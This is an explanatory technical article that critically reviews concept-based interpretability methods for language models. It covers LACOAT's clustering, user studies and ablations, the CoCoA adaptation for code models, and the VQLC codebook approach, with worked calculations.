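| Is the concept related to the input? | Yes / no | 28 / 0 | 20 / 2 | 48 / 2 |
| Does the concept help you understand the prediction? | Helps / neutral / hinders | 27 / 1 / 0 | 17 / 5 / 0 | 44 / 6 / 0 |
| Does the generated text help you understand the prediction? | Helps / neutral / hinders | 16 / 10 / 2 | 1 / 19 / 2 | 17 / 29 / 4 |
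| Does the text describe the concept accurately? | Yes / no | 17 / 11 | 5 / 17 | 22 / 28 |
| Is the text relevant to the task? | Yes / no | 17 / 11 | 6 / 16 | 23 / 27 |

The concept itself helped in 44 of the 50 cases and never hindered. It helped with 96% of the correct predictions and 77% of the incorrect ones, though in such a small sample that gap could be due to chance.

PlausiFyer's text about the same concepts was much less helpful. It helped in 17 cases, made no difference in 29 and hindered in 4. Of the 17 cases where it helped, 16 were correct predictions and only one was among the 22 errors.

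For most of the errors, ChatGPT replied that the input and the concept were unrelated. A misclassified review often lands in a mixed cluster or among reviews with the opposite sentiment, where a relation is harder to find. Yu and colleagues suggest that such a reply could warn users that the prediction may be wrong. But the annotators saw a relation in 20 of the 22 errors, so ChatGPT must often have missed one that people noticed.

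According to Yu and colleagues, most annotators considered these replies a hindrance, yet the table lists only two hindering texts among the errors. Averaging may explain this, because two votes for "helps" and two for "hinders" average to neutral. So some of the 29 neutral cases may be ones where the annotators disagreed.

Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.35 on the first question to 0.80 on the last. As in the study of BERT's clusters, these values come from comparing each annotator with the combined answer, which makes agreement look higher than it was.

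Also, 44% of the predictions in the study were wrong, whereas the fine-tuned sentiment models normally get only 4% to 6% of reviews wrong. If 5% had been wrong and the text had helped at the same rates, it would have helped in about 55% of cases instead of 34%.

The result for concepts is encouraging, but it is evidence only that the explanations are plausible. Annotators knew the prediction when they judged whether the concept helped to explain it. Someone who knows that the model classified a review as negative can probably connect that prediction to almost any cluster of negative reviews. A control with randomly chosen clusters of the same label would have shown how much the result depends on LACOAT finding the right cluster.

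In a harder test, people don't see the model's prediction and have to guess it from the explanation. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, 14 people did this for film reviews using only word clouds from LACOAT-style clusters. They matched the model's prediction 54% of the time, while random guessing would give about 50%. The task might have been easier with example sentences, which make up LACOAT's last-layer explanations.

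### Why the generated text is unreliable

Even for correct predictions, annotators judged 11 of the 28 texts inaccurate and 11 irrelevant to the task. Adding the predicted label to the prompt wouldn't solve this, because ChatGPT then justifies the label even when the label is wrong.

Yu and colleagues list other known weaknesses of language models that affect PlausiFyer, including biases towards items in certain positions in the prompt and towards longer answers, and sensitivity to the prompt's wording. They suggest having several models propose and compare explanations, but they didn't test this. A current model would probably describe clusters more accurately than the ChatGPT of 2024, but if it saw the label, it might also write a more convincing defence of a wrong prediction.

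Developers can avoid most of these problems by reading the cluster itself, which helped annotators more than twice as often as the text did.

### Comparison with integrated gradients and COCKATIEL

The second study compared LACOAT with integrated gradients and with COCKATIEL. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) expresses the last-layer vectors of text excerpts as sums of a few learned concepts with non-negative weights. It ranks the concepts by how much the model's output varies when the weights change, and links each concept to words by removing words and measuring how far the concept's weight falls.

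If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the vectors of the excerpts, COCKATIEL looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ holds one excerpt's weights on those concepts. A review could have a weight of 0.7 on a concept about dull plots and 0.2 on one about good acting, whereas LACOAT would put its [CLS] vector in a single cluster. COCKATIEL also measures how much each concept affects the output, which LACOAT's clustering doesn't do.

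Jourdan and colleagues checked the ranking of concepts on film reviews. Removing concepts in order of importance changed the model's output faster than removing them in random order. But people have to name the concepts by hand, and the team left it to later work to test whether the explanations help anyone predict what the model will do.

To compare the three methods, four annotators scored each one on 100 predictions, from 1 (very useful) to 3 (not useful). They could see the input, the correct label and the prediction. The annotators scored LACOAT as well as or better than both other methods in 85%, 72%, 77% and 87% of samples. Averaging their scores before comparing the methods raised the figure to 89%. Their agreement with the averaged ranking was only fair (kappa 0.37).

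"As well as or better" includes ties, and annotators could give as many ties as they liked. If an annotator gave every method a 1, LACOAT, integrated gradients and COCKATIEL would all be at 100%. Yu and colleagues don't report how often LACOAT was strictly better, or the corresponding percentages for the other two methods.

One can work out what random scoring would produce. If each score is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the chance that neither of the other methods beats LACOAT is

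$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{4}{9} + \frac{1}{9}\right) = \frac{14}{27} \approx 52\%$$

The three terms correspond to LACOAT scoring 1, 2 and 3. For the average of four random scores, ties are rarer and the figure is about 42%. LACOAT's 89% is well above this, so the annotators tended to rate it highly, although the result is still compatible with many ties.

LACOAT also had an advantage because annotators saw its explanations for layers 0, 6 and 12, but saw integrated gradients only for layer 0 and COCKATIEL only for layer 12. Yu and colleagues defend this by saying they used the best setting for each method, since integrated gradients at layer 12 would highlight only [CLS]. But LACOAT uses integrated gradients to choose its words, so its layer-0 explanation contains some of the same information, plus clusters. A fairer comparison would have given annotators a similar amount of material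 for each method.

### Whether the clusters match the labels

No one knows the correct clusters for a model's vectors, so Yu and colleagues used the task's labels as a substitute. For tagging, a cluster matches if more than 90% of its words have the same part of speech. For the other tasks, it matches if at least 90% of its tokens come from texts with the same label. These are the shares of matching clusters in the last layer:

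| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 87% | 83% | 86% | – |
| Sentiment | 78% | 95% | 94% | 67% |
| Toxicity | 88% | 99% | 96% | 45% |
| Inference | 0% | 82% | 58% | – |

(For Llama 2 on toxicity, the paper's text gives 83%, but its own counts are 90 matching clusters out of 199.)

Many of the clusters that don't match a part of speech still make sense. One groups countries with their adjectives, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish". For the sentence tasks, the high shares of matching clusters mostly confirm that fine-tuning arranges the last layer by label, not that the clusters capture anything more specific. A cluster whose members share only a label adds nothing to the prediction.

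On inference, the task of judging how one sentence relates to another, BERT gets 84% of test pairs right, yet surprisingly none of its 400 clusters matches a label. This may be because the differences BERT uses to choose a label are small compared with the other differences between its vectors, so Ward clustering misses them. Yu and colleagues suspect instead that the task is too complex for BERT to capture, but that seems less likely given its 84% accuracy on a task with three possible answers.

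The test of PredictionAttributor measures how often the most salient token belongs to a cluster that matches the predicted label. In the last layer, the rate is over 98% for the fine-tuned models on sentiment and toxicity, and 90% to 94% on tagging. For Llama 2, it is about 71% on sentiment and 44% on toxicity, where the model's safety filter blocked many of the comments.

For the sentence classifiers, though, the 98% measures how well the [CLS] vectors separate by label. It doesn't test integrated gradients, because [CLS] is the only token the method can select in the last layer. In the lower layers, the method can select other tokens, but few clusters match a label, so the check can't show whether its selections are good.

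### Assigning new words to clusters

Yu and colleagues tested ConceptMapper by measuring its accuracy on the held-out tenth of the clustered vectors. The table shows this accuracy and the share of clusters that match a label for BERT's sentiment model.

| Layer | Clusters matching a label | Correct cluster ranked first | Correct cluster in top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
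| 5 | 14% | 97.19% | 99.94% |
| 10 | 39% | 83.09% | 97.75% |
| 12 | 78% | 68.24% | 94.24% |

The perfect score at layer 0 is easy to achieve because all occurrences of a word have nearly the same vector there, and ConceptMapper has usually seen the word in training. In the last layer, ConceptMapper gets nearly one assignment in three wrong. Its accuracy is lower for XLM-RoBERTa on sentiment, at 55.3%, and reaches 84% to 87% for the three tagging models.

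(The inference results for RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa can't be right as published. Many of the numbers are identical to those for toxicity, and in several of RoBERTa's layers the correct cluster is in the top two less often than it is in first place, which is impossible.)

Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to clusters being so close together in the last layer that ConceptMapper confuses them. For example, suppose each vector is a single number, and two clusters of equal size each have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible boundary assigns 98% of new members correctly if the centres are 4 apart, but only 69% if they are 1 apart.

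ConceptMapper's top five clusters usually include the correct one, which supports this account. Five clusters picked at random from 400 would include it only 1.25% of the time.

Yu and colleagues connect the crowding to anisotropy, in which representations occupy a narrow cone, as Ethayarajh found in the upper layers of language models. For these errors to occur, the clusters have to be close together relative to their own width. A narrow cone alone wouldn't cause them, because adding the same large vector to every representation would narrow the cone without changing the distances between representations.

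Fine-tuning probably contributes to this. Of the 400 clusters in BERT's last layer, 230 are negative and 81 are positive. Training pulls reviews with the same label together, so the boundaries between clusters often split what the classifier treats as a single group. Tagging requires the model to separate over 40 labels, which may be why ConceptMapper does better on that task.

Llama 2 doesn't fit the pattern. Its accuracy drops from 97.55% in the first layer to 19.90% at layer 4, then mostly rises to 66.47% in the last layer, the highest after the embeddings. Yu and colleagues describe the change from the first layer to the last as a similar decline.

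The score for Llama 2's first layer is probably an artefact. The clusters for this model contain only the last token of each prompt. If all prompts end with the same token, their layer-0 vectors are nearly identical, and Ward clustering would produce one huge cluster and 399 tiny ones. The published counts fit this explanation, since 399 clusters match a label and one doesn't. Always choosing the huge cluster would then be right about 97% of the time.

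When ConceptMapper picks the wrong cluster, LACOAT explains the prediction with the wrong training examples, and nothing in the explanation indicates the mistake. This matters little if the wrong cluster closely resembles the right one, such as another group of similar negative reviews. But in the invented review with "sick" stunts, choosing "vile, gross, revolting" instead of "wicked, insane, killer" would reverse the explanation.

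Yu and colleagues didn't measure how similar the wrong clusters were to the right ones. Showing several clusters with their probabilities would at least let users see when the choice was close. Yu and colleagues also report a single accuracy for words and [CLS] tokens together, although last-layer explanations for sentences depend only on [CLS].

ConceptMapper is much more reliable in the middle layers, with 96.44% accuracy at layer 6 of BERT's sentiment model. Those are also the layers where LACOAT can still explain individual words, so this reliability helps anyone who wants to know which use of a word the model represented.

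### Removing a concept

The last test, concept ablation, asks whether the information in a concept affects the prediction. Yu and colleagues averaged the vectors in the cluster that LACOAT had chosen to get a concept vector $v_c$. They then subtracted it from the final [CLS] vector and let the classifier predict again:

$$z'_{\mathrm{CLS}} = z_{\mathrm{CLS}} - v_c$$

For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length and averaged the results of five attempts. The table gives the results for RoBERTa.

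| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the concept | Labels flipped | Accuracy with a random vector removed | Labels flipped by a random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 96.09% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 91.93% | 0.13% |
| Inference | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 88.12% | 0.55% |

Removing the concept flipped nearly half of the predictions for sentiment and toxicity, while subtracting random vectors had almost no effect. It is unclear whether this proves faithfulness, because a cluster's average is far more similar to the [CLS] vectors in that cluster than a random vector is, so subtracting the average removes much more of those vectors.

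Because there are only two possible labels, every flipped prediction went either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the number in each direction can be calculated. Let $a$ be the percentage of all sentiment predictions that went from right to wrong, and $b$ the percentage that went from wrong to right. Then $a + b = 43.98$ and $a - b = 96.31 - 55.91 = 40.40$, so $a = 42.19$ and $b = 1.79$. Removing the concept therefore flipped 44% of the predictions that were originally right and 49% of those that were originally wrong, which are similar rates.

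The reported accuracies are slightly inconsistent. On sentiment, a random vector flipped only 0.14% of labels, which can't change accuracy by more than 0.14 points, yet the reported accuracy differs from the original by 0.22 points. The original accuracy may come from a different set of reviews. The discrepancy is far too small to affect the main result.

For inference, removing the concept flipped only 8.83% of labels. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because the task requires reasoning over more than one sentence, and the relevant information is spread across several concepts. One could test this by removing the vectors of several nearby clusters at once. If Yu and colleagues are right, this should flip many more labels than removing the same number of unrelated clusters. Until someone runs this test, there is much less reason to think that LACOAT's explanations for inference identify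 what the model used.

The published ablation covers only RoBERTa, and later results suggest that the effect is smaller in other models. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* repeats the test with a different way of removing the concept and measures the change in the model's confidence. On the sentiment task, removing LACOAT's concepts changed confidence by 0.484 for RoBERTa, but by only 0.041 for Llama 2 and 0.063 for Qwen2.5.

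### Limits on data, cost and tasks

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Ward clustering can't easily handle a corpus of a million tokens, but they argue that keeping 20 occurrences of each word works well in practice and that most real tasks have limited data anyway. They also want evidence that k-means finds equally good clusters, since it assumes that clusters are roughly spherical. In later measurements, LACOAT's clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed on anything larger.

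LACOAT takes more computation than integrated gradients alone. It also needs access to the model's internal vectors and to suitable training data, so it can't be used on closed models such as ChatGPT. For an open model like Llama, Yu and colleagues suggest clustering the training data for a specific task instead of the model's original training data. They consider LACOAT poorly suited to free-form text generation, where the output can be any word in the vocabulary instead of one of a few labels.

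Reasoning across sentences is also a problem for LACOAT's explanations. "The shop is open" and "The shop closed an hour ago" contradict each other because of how "open" relates to "closed". Other contradictory pairs may have nothing else in common with this one, so a cluster of such pairs reveals little beyond the label. Yu and colleagues propose using the tree of merges from Ward clustering so that an explanation could include how clusters relate, but they leave this for future work because comparing such trees needs further research.

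## Telling apart the uses of a symbol in program code

The symbol `<` has several unrelated uses in program code. In `i < 10` it compares two numbers. In the Java type `List<String>` it introduces the type of item the list may contain, and in `<?php` it is part of the tag that starts a block of PHP. If a classifier identifies a file as PHP and a saliency method highlights `<`, the highlight doesn't show which use mattered. An opening tag is strong evidence that the file is PHP, but a comparison is not, because nearly every language has comparisons.

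*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, by Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), adapts LACOAT to this problem under the name Code Concept Analysis (CoCoA). Clusters are easier to check against syntax in code than in ordinary text, because a parser can work out the grammatical role of every token from the rules of the language, without annotators or a tagger that makes mistakes.

### Clustering and labelling code tokens

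Sharma and colleagues took programs from Project CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. (The paper's main text mentions 30,000 programs, but its appendix gives about 4,000.) They ran the programs through two encoders from the early 2020s, CodeBERT and UniXCoder, and a 2024 decoder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. They used k-means to group each layer's token vectors into 350 clusters, because Ward clustering could handle only small subsets of the data.

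They dropped tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because these formed large, uninformative clusters. About 310,000 tokens remained, or nearly 900 per cluster. The symbol `<` evidently stayed under the limit, since it appears in the published clusters. In a larger collection it would soon exceed the limit, because so many loops contain a comparison like `i < n`. The clusters would then include no uses of `<`, but the method would still assign every new `<` to one of them.

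Tree-sitter, a parser that covers many programming languages, supplied the syntactic labels. Computer science students, who annotated 500 clusters, and then a language model supplied the labels for meaning. The paper gives the model as GPT-4o in one place and Gemini 2.0 Flash in another. When the prompt listed only a cluster's tokens, the model labelled `<` as an opening bracket where it marked a type constraint. Someone reading a saliency map has the same problem. Adding lines of code and worked examples to the prompt helped, and a single expert then preferred the model's semantic tags to the students' for 83.2% of clusters.

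The labelled clusters form a dataset called CodeConceptNet. One cluster contains `public`, `private` and `protected`, which control access to parts of a program, and another contains the mathematical functions `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. Other clusters have little to do with what the code does, such as one containing the variable names `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`, which all end in 1.

### Changes across layers and with fine-tuning

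Clusters based on spelling are most common in the lower layers, as they are in BERT. Matches with syntactic labels are most common in the early and middle layers, then level off or decline.

The best layer for studying syntax probably differs between models, as it does for separating word senses. Wilam (2026, *What, Where, and How*) looked for neurons that respond to a construct such as a loop but not to its keyword in a comment or string. For both Python and Rust, the share of such neurons was highest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. However, this evidence is about neurons rather than clusters.

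Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned the two encoders on three tasks and clustered their vectors again. A cluster matched a syntactic label if at least 90% of its tokens had that label. The table shows how many of the 350 clusters matched a label and how many different labels the matching clusters covered.

| Training | CodeBERT: matching clusters | CodeBERT: labels covered | UniXCoder: matching clusters | UniXCoder: labels covered |
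| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training only | 328 | 36 | 96 | 5 |
| Labelling tokens by syntax | 341 | 55 | 343 | 48 |
| Detecting compile errors | 306 | 25 | 248 | 20 |
| Identifying the language | 295 | 21 | 227 | 24 |

Training on syntax increased the number of matches in both models. The other two tasks reduced syntactic alignment in CodeBERT, but both more than doubled the number of matching clusters in UniXCoder. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless write that these two tasks reduced syntactic alignment, which they interpret as a shift towards more abstract concepts.

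The last row is also hard to compare with the others because it comes from different programs, in six languages. The parser's list of possible labels was longer too. CodeBERT's 21 labels were 12.7% of the list, which implies about 165 labels, whereas 36 labels were 50% of the list for the pre-trained model, which implies 72. The published fall in coverage from 50% to 12.7% therefore looks much larger than the fall from 36 labels to 21. (The text also says that only two or three clusters were unaligned after language training, but 55 had no matching syntactic label. The smaller number may refer to semantic tags.)

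A syntactic match alone gives little information about a cluster. In the pre-trained CodeBERT, 328 clusters share 36 labels, an average of nine clusters per label, so something other than the label must separate clusters with the same label.

### Explaining a highlighted symbol

Sharma and colleagues clustered three models but explained the predictions of only one, a fine-tuned CodeBERT. Like LACOAT, they selected salient tokens with integrated gradients and assigned them to clusters with a logistic regression classifier. If a salient `<` is assigned to a cluster with `>`, `==` and `!=`, the model has probably represented it as a comparison. In one of their PHP examples, the cluster instead indicated that `<` was part of an opening tag.

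A result like the PHP one could also arise because fine-tuning can create clusters whose members mostly come from texts with the same label, as Durrani and colleagues found for sentiment. A language classifier might therefore group `<` with other PHP tokens because they all come from PHP files, whatever each token does. One could check whether the `<` in ordinary PHP comparisons is in the same cluster as the `<` in opening tags. If it is, the cluster reflects the language of the file rather than the use of the symbol.

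A language model then writes the explanation. The prompt includes the language of the code and a question about whether the cluster helps predict that language. Yu and colleagues left both the prediction and the correct label out of LACOAT's prompt to avoid biasing the explanation.

### How stable the clusters are

If clusters reflect what tokens do, they should change little when someone renames a variable. Sharma and colleagues edited the programs in 11 ways that were meant to preserve their behaviour, clustered the new vectors, and used the Cluster Sensitivity Index (CSI) to compare the results.

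The index uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that two clusters share divided by the number of tokens in either. An algorithm pairs each old cluster $c_i$ with a different new cluster $c'_{\pi(i)}$, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible. For $K$ clusters,

$$\mathrm{CSI} = 1 - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{|c_i \cap c'_{\pi(i)}|}{|c_i \cup c'_{\pi(i)}|}$$

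A CSI of 0 means the clusters are identical. Suppose {a, b, c} and {d, e} become {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Each cluster has a Jaccard similarity of ⅔ with its new version, so the CSI is 0.33, although only one of the five tokens has moved.

| Edit | CSI |
| --- | --- |
| Substituting standard names for identifiers | 0.00 |
| Negating Boolean expressions | 0.23 |
| Introducing pointers | 0.27 |
| Replacing switch statements with conditionals | 0.30 |
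| Changing the scope of variables | 0.32 |
| Renaming identifiers | 0.32 |
| Changing capitalisation (two versions) | 0.33 |
| Inserting statements that do nothing | 0.42 |
| Inserting instrumentation code | 0.44 |
| Randomising the order of statements | 0.47 |

If clusters keep their size, a CSI of 0.33 means that about a fifth of a typical cluster's members changed, and 0.47 means about three tenths. The paper reports an average CSI of 0.288, but that includes three results for fine-tuned models, two of which are exactly 0. The 11 edits alone average 0.312. One of them also scored 0, most likely because it changed nothing in these programs, and the other ten average 0.343.

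Sharma and colleagues conclude that the clusters are robust to superficial changes. That's hard to judge without knowing how much the clusters would change if K-means were rerun on the unedited programs. K-means can give different clusters from different starting points, which is why *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* reports running it with three random seeds. If a new seed alone produced a CSI of 0.30, renaming would hardly matter, but if it produced 0.05, renaming would account for most of the change.

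For comparison, R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* gives rules of thumb for a similar test that clusters random resamples of the same data. A stable cluster should have an average Jaccard similarity of at least 0.75. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the cluster's membership is highly doubtful, and below 0.6 the cluster should not be trusted. Renaming gives a similarity of 0.68, and the three most disruptive edits give 0.53 to 0.58.

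These thresholds are probably too strict for the CSI, because the resampling test compares each cluster with its most similar counterpart, while the CSI allows each new cluster only one partner. The CSI also rises if a renamed variable counts as a different token, even when the variable's vector stays in the same group. Shuffling statements can change what a program does, and then the vectors should change.

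The average also hides differences between clusters. The comparison operators might stay together under every edit while clusters of variable names split up. Explanations of `<` would then be reliable despite a CSI of 0.33. Publishing the similarity for each cluster would show whether this is the case.

Even when clusters are unstable, the model may still encode what a token does. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev et al., 2026) trained probes on five newer models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, to identify a variable's role, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value so far. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 0.88. A probe can learn to ignore the directions that encode spelling, whereas k-means gives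 every direction the same weight.

### What the user study measured

In the user study, three researchers with experience in programming languages judged explanations of the language classifier's predictions. For each prediction, they saw the code, the most salient token, the predicted language, a word cloud of the cluster and the generated explanation. They answered two questions:

- Does the token by itself indicate which language the code is in? They answered yes in 24.3% of cases.
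- Does the additional information about the cluster help with the prediction? They answered yes in 48.6% of cases.

Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 on the first question and 0.53 on the second.

The paper's main claim depends on a third figure, 37.0%, which is described in two ways. In the main text, the cluster helped in "an additional 37.0%" of cases, which means a share of all cases. In the appendix, 37.0% is a share of the cases in which the token was not enough. Those were 75.7% of the total, so by that definition the cluster would have added a useful explanation in only 28.0% of all cases.

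| | 37.0% of all cases | 37.0% of cases where the token was not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token was enough | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| Token was not enough, but the cluster helped | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| Neither | 38.7% | 47.7% |

Both readings fit the 48.6% figure, which also includes cases where the cluster helped even though the token was already enough. Those cases would be 11.6% of all cases on the first reading and 20.6% on the second.

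According to the abstract, concepts improved explainability by 37 percentage points over integrated gradients. This is correct only on the first reading, and only if "helps" is counted the same as "is enough by itself". "Helps" is easier to meet, so some of the gain comes from the wording of the questions. On either reading, the annotators found both the token and the cluster unhelpful in more than a third of cases.

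The generated text may have raised the figures for clusters, because it included a language model's opinion on whether the cluster helped, and annotators read this before answering the same question themselves. A fairer test would have left the text out. As in the human evaluation of LACOAT, annotators also knew the prediction and had no randomly chosen clusters for comparison, so the study measures only plausibility.

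The results also cover only one fairly easy task. Sharma and colleagues tried to explain compile-error detection too, but the saliency scores were unstable in complex code. This is a serious limitation for debugging code models, because a missing declaration or a wrong type is an error only in relation to other parts of the program.

### Whether code models use these distinctions

CoCoA doesn't test whether removing a concept changes the prediction. Later studies of individual neurons give some evidence that code models treat different uses of a token differently.

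*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) compared how a small, sparse transformer from OpenAI responded to real Python statements and to code in which the same keyword appeared only in a string, a comment or a name. For six one-line statements such as `import` and `break`, 16 neurons in one layer responded strongly and consistently to the statement, and 10 of them did not respond that way to the bare keyword. For built-in functions, all 36 neurons that responded strongly and consistently to the function also responded to its bare name.

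*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) compares two uses of the Python token `for`, which can begin a loop or appear inside a comprehension, a one-line expression that builds a list. For each use, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B that responded most. The two sets overlapped by about 25%, compared with 5% for random sets and 87% for the same use measured again with new prompts. The model therefore represents the two uses largely, but not completely, separately.

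Wilam then switched off the neurons for 16 constructs and measured how well the model predicted tokens that the grammar requires. The median loss rose by 0.40 nats more than with random neurons switched off, equivalent to the correct token's probability falling by a further third. This is better evidence than a user study can provide that the model uses what the neurons encode. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the distinction between constructs, because many of the neurons respond to several constructs, and removing such neurons might do more damage than removing random ones even if the model doesn't use the distinction. Switching off the neurons for a different construct would be a stricter comparison.

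Where one reads the vector also matters, especially in decoders. Vasson and colleagues tested whether their probes could distinguish a program from an edited version in which the variable no longer had its role. The probes ranked the original higher only 50% to 59% of the time at the variable's own token (chance is 50%), but 79% to 92% of the time at the end of the statement. Many roles depend on code after the variable's name, which a decoder hasn't processed when it computes the vector for that name. For the same reason, if a decoder processes `<?php` as several tokens, clusters of `<` vectors may be unable to separate opening tags from other uses, even if the model distinguishes them one token later.

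## VQLC and a learned codebook in place of clustering

LACOAT's Ward clustering runs out of memory on a large corpus. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) introduces VQLC, which replaces the clustering with a learned codebook. Like LACOAT, VQLC explains a prediction by showing the training words or texts grouped with a salient token.

K-means also solves the memory problem. The VQLC team argues for a new method because k-means may find less coherent concepts than Ward clustering. Hawasly and colleagues found evidence against this. In their study, k-means did better on part-of-speech tags and on both other tagging tasks, with 58.8% of its clusters matching a semantic tag, against 46.8% for Ward clustering. They also tried merging vectors that lay close together before Ward clustering, which cut about 900,000 vectors to roughly 250,000. After this step, 62.0% of the clusters matched a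 part of speech, still fewer than with k-means, and the procedure needed 421 GB of memory. But tagging concerns single words, and VQLC's main use is explaining classifiers of whole texts, where k-means could do worse.

### Encoder, codebook and decoder

Vector quantization replaces each vector with the closest one from a short list. *Codebook Features* (2023) describes it as a classical technique in signal processing, where it saves space. With a list of 400 vectors, a vector's position in the list fits in 9 bits, while a vector of 768 32-bit numbers takes over 24,000 bits.

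Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built this into a neural network, the VQ-VAE. An encoder turns an input into a vector $z$. The network then picks the closest codebook vector,

$$k = \arg\min_j \|z - e_j\|$$

and a decoder has to rebuild the input from $e_k$ alone. Good reconstructions from so few vectors are possible only if the codebook captures what many inputs have in common. On recorded speech, van den Oord and colleagues trained a codebook of 128 vectors without any labels. They then matched each vector to its most likely phoneme, a basic speech sound. This identified the right one of 41 phonemes 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes.

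VQLC does the same with vectors that a language model has already computed. The language model stays frozen, so training changes only the encoder, the codebook and the decoder. *Codebook Features* instead puts a codebook inside each hidden layer, so the language model itself computes with the codebook vectors, but this makes it a different model from the one somebody wanted to explain.

Let $h$ be the language model's vector for a token, $z$ the encoder's output for it, and $\hat{h}$ the decoder's reconstruction. Training minimises

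$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \beta\, \|z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is the commitment loss, which penalises the encoder for outputs far from their assigned codebook vectors. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the training algorithm treat $e_k$ as a constant, so the second term updates only the encoder. Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs could keep growing while the codebook lagged behind. VQLC sets $\beta$ to 0.25, the value that van den Oord and colleagues used.

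The original VQ-VAE had a third term that pulled codebook vectors towards the encoder's outputs. VQLC moves them with a running average instead:

$$N_k \leftarrow \gamma N_k + (1-\gamma)\, n_k, \qquad m_k \leftarrow \gamma m_k + (1-\gamma) \sum_{z \to k} z, \qquad e_k = \frac{m_k}{N_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of tokens in the current batch assigned to vector $k$, and the sum runs over their encoder outputs. The decay $\gamma$ is close to 1, so each batch moves the codebook only slightly.

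### An example with three codebook vectors

Suppose the codebook is $e_1 = (0, 0)$, $e_2 = (4, 0)$ and $e_3 = (0, 4)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the encoder double every number and the decoder halve it. The batch contains two occurrences of "sick", one from "The stunts are sick" and one from "The child was sick".

| Token | $h$ | $z$ | Squared distance to $e_1$ | To $e_2$ | To $e_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
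| "sick" (stunts) | (1.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| "sick" (child) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 17 |

The slang use goes to $e_2$, which the decoder turns into (2, 0). For this use, the reconstruction loss is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and the commitment loss is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, for a total of 1. The medical use goes to $e_1$, and its two losses are 0.25 each. The total loss for the batch is 1.5.

Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that $N_2 = 1$ and $m_2 = (4, 0)$ before the update to $e_2$. One token went to $e_2$, so $N_2$ stays at 1 and $m_2$ becomes 0.9 × (4, 0) + 0.1 × (3, 1) = (3.9, 0.1). Since $N_2$ is 1, this is also the new $e_2$. The loss for the slang use falls from 1 to 0.81.

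Van den Oord and colleagues describe this running average as an online version of the k-means update. If the encoder and decoder left every vector unchanged, the procedure would essentially be k-means in small batches. Any advantage VQLC has over k-means in finding concepts must come from its encoder and decoder, or from the extra steps it takes during training.

### Training through a choice

Training the encoder requires knowing how the loss changes when its output moves slightly. But moving $z$ from (3, 1) to (3.01, 1) leaves $e_2$ closest, so the reconstruction doesn't change. The true gradient is zero, and the encoder would learn nothing from the reconstruction loss.

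The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which computes how the decoder's input should change and applies that change directly to the encoder's output, skipping the choice in between. In the example (before the update of $e_2$), the decoder produced (2, 0) and the target was (1.5, 0.5). The decoder's input should therefore move in the direction (−0.5, 0.5), so the estimator moves $z$ in that direction.

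This takes $z$ further from $e_2$, although the decoder received $e_2$, not $z$. The further apart they are, the less reason there is to expect a gradient calculated at $e_2$ to suit $z$. According to *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023), this is why the commitment loss pulls the two together. With $\beta = 0.25$, its push on $z$ is (0.5, −0.5). Here that happens to cancel the push away from $e_2$ exactly, so only the codebook update reduces the loss.

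### Unused codebook vectors

In the example, no token went to $e_3$, so $N_3$ and $m_3$ both shrink by 10% per batch. Their ratio doesn't change, and $e_3$ stays at (0, 4), where it is wasted unless a token later lands near it.

Most of a codebook can go unused. Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models Using Discrete Latent Variables*, describe a rich-get-richer effect in which vectors already close to many encoder outputs receive the strongest updates, until only a few vectors are used. The problem persists, and Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, address it by moving unselected vectors along with the encoder. *NSVQ* (2026) also attributes it to the combination of a changing encoder and codebook updates that reach only the selected vectors. Freezing the language model removes one source of movement in VQLC, but VQLC's own encoder still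 changes during training.

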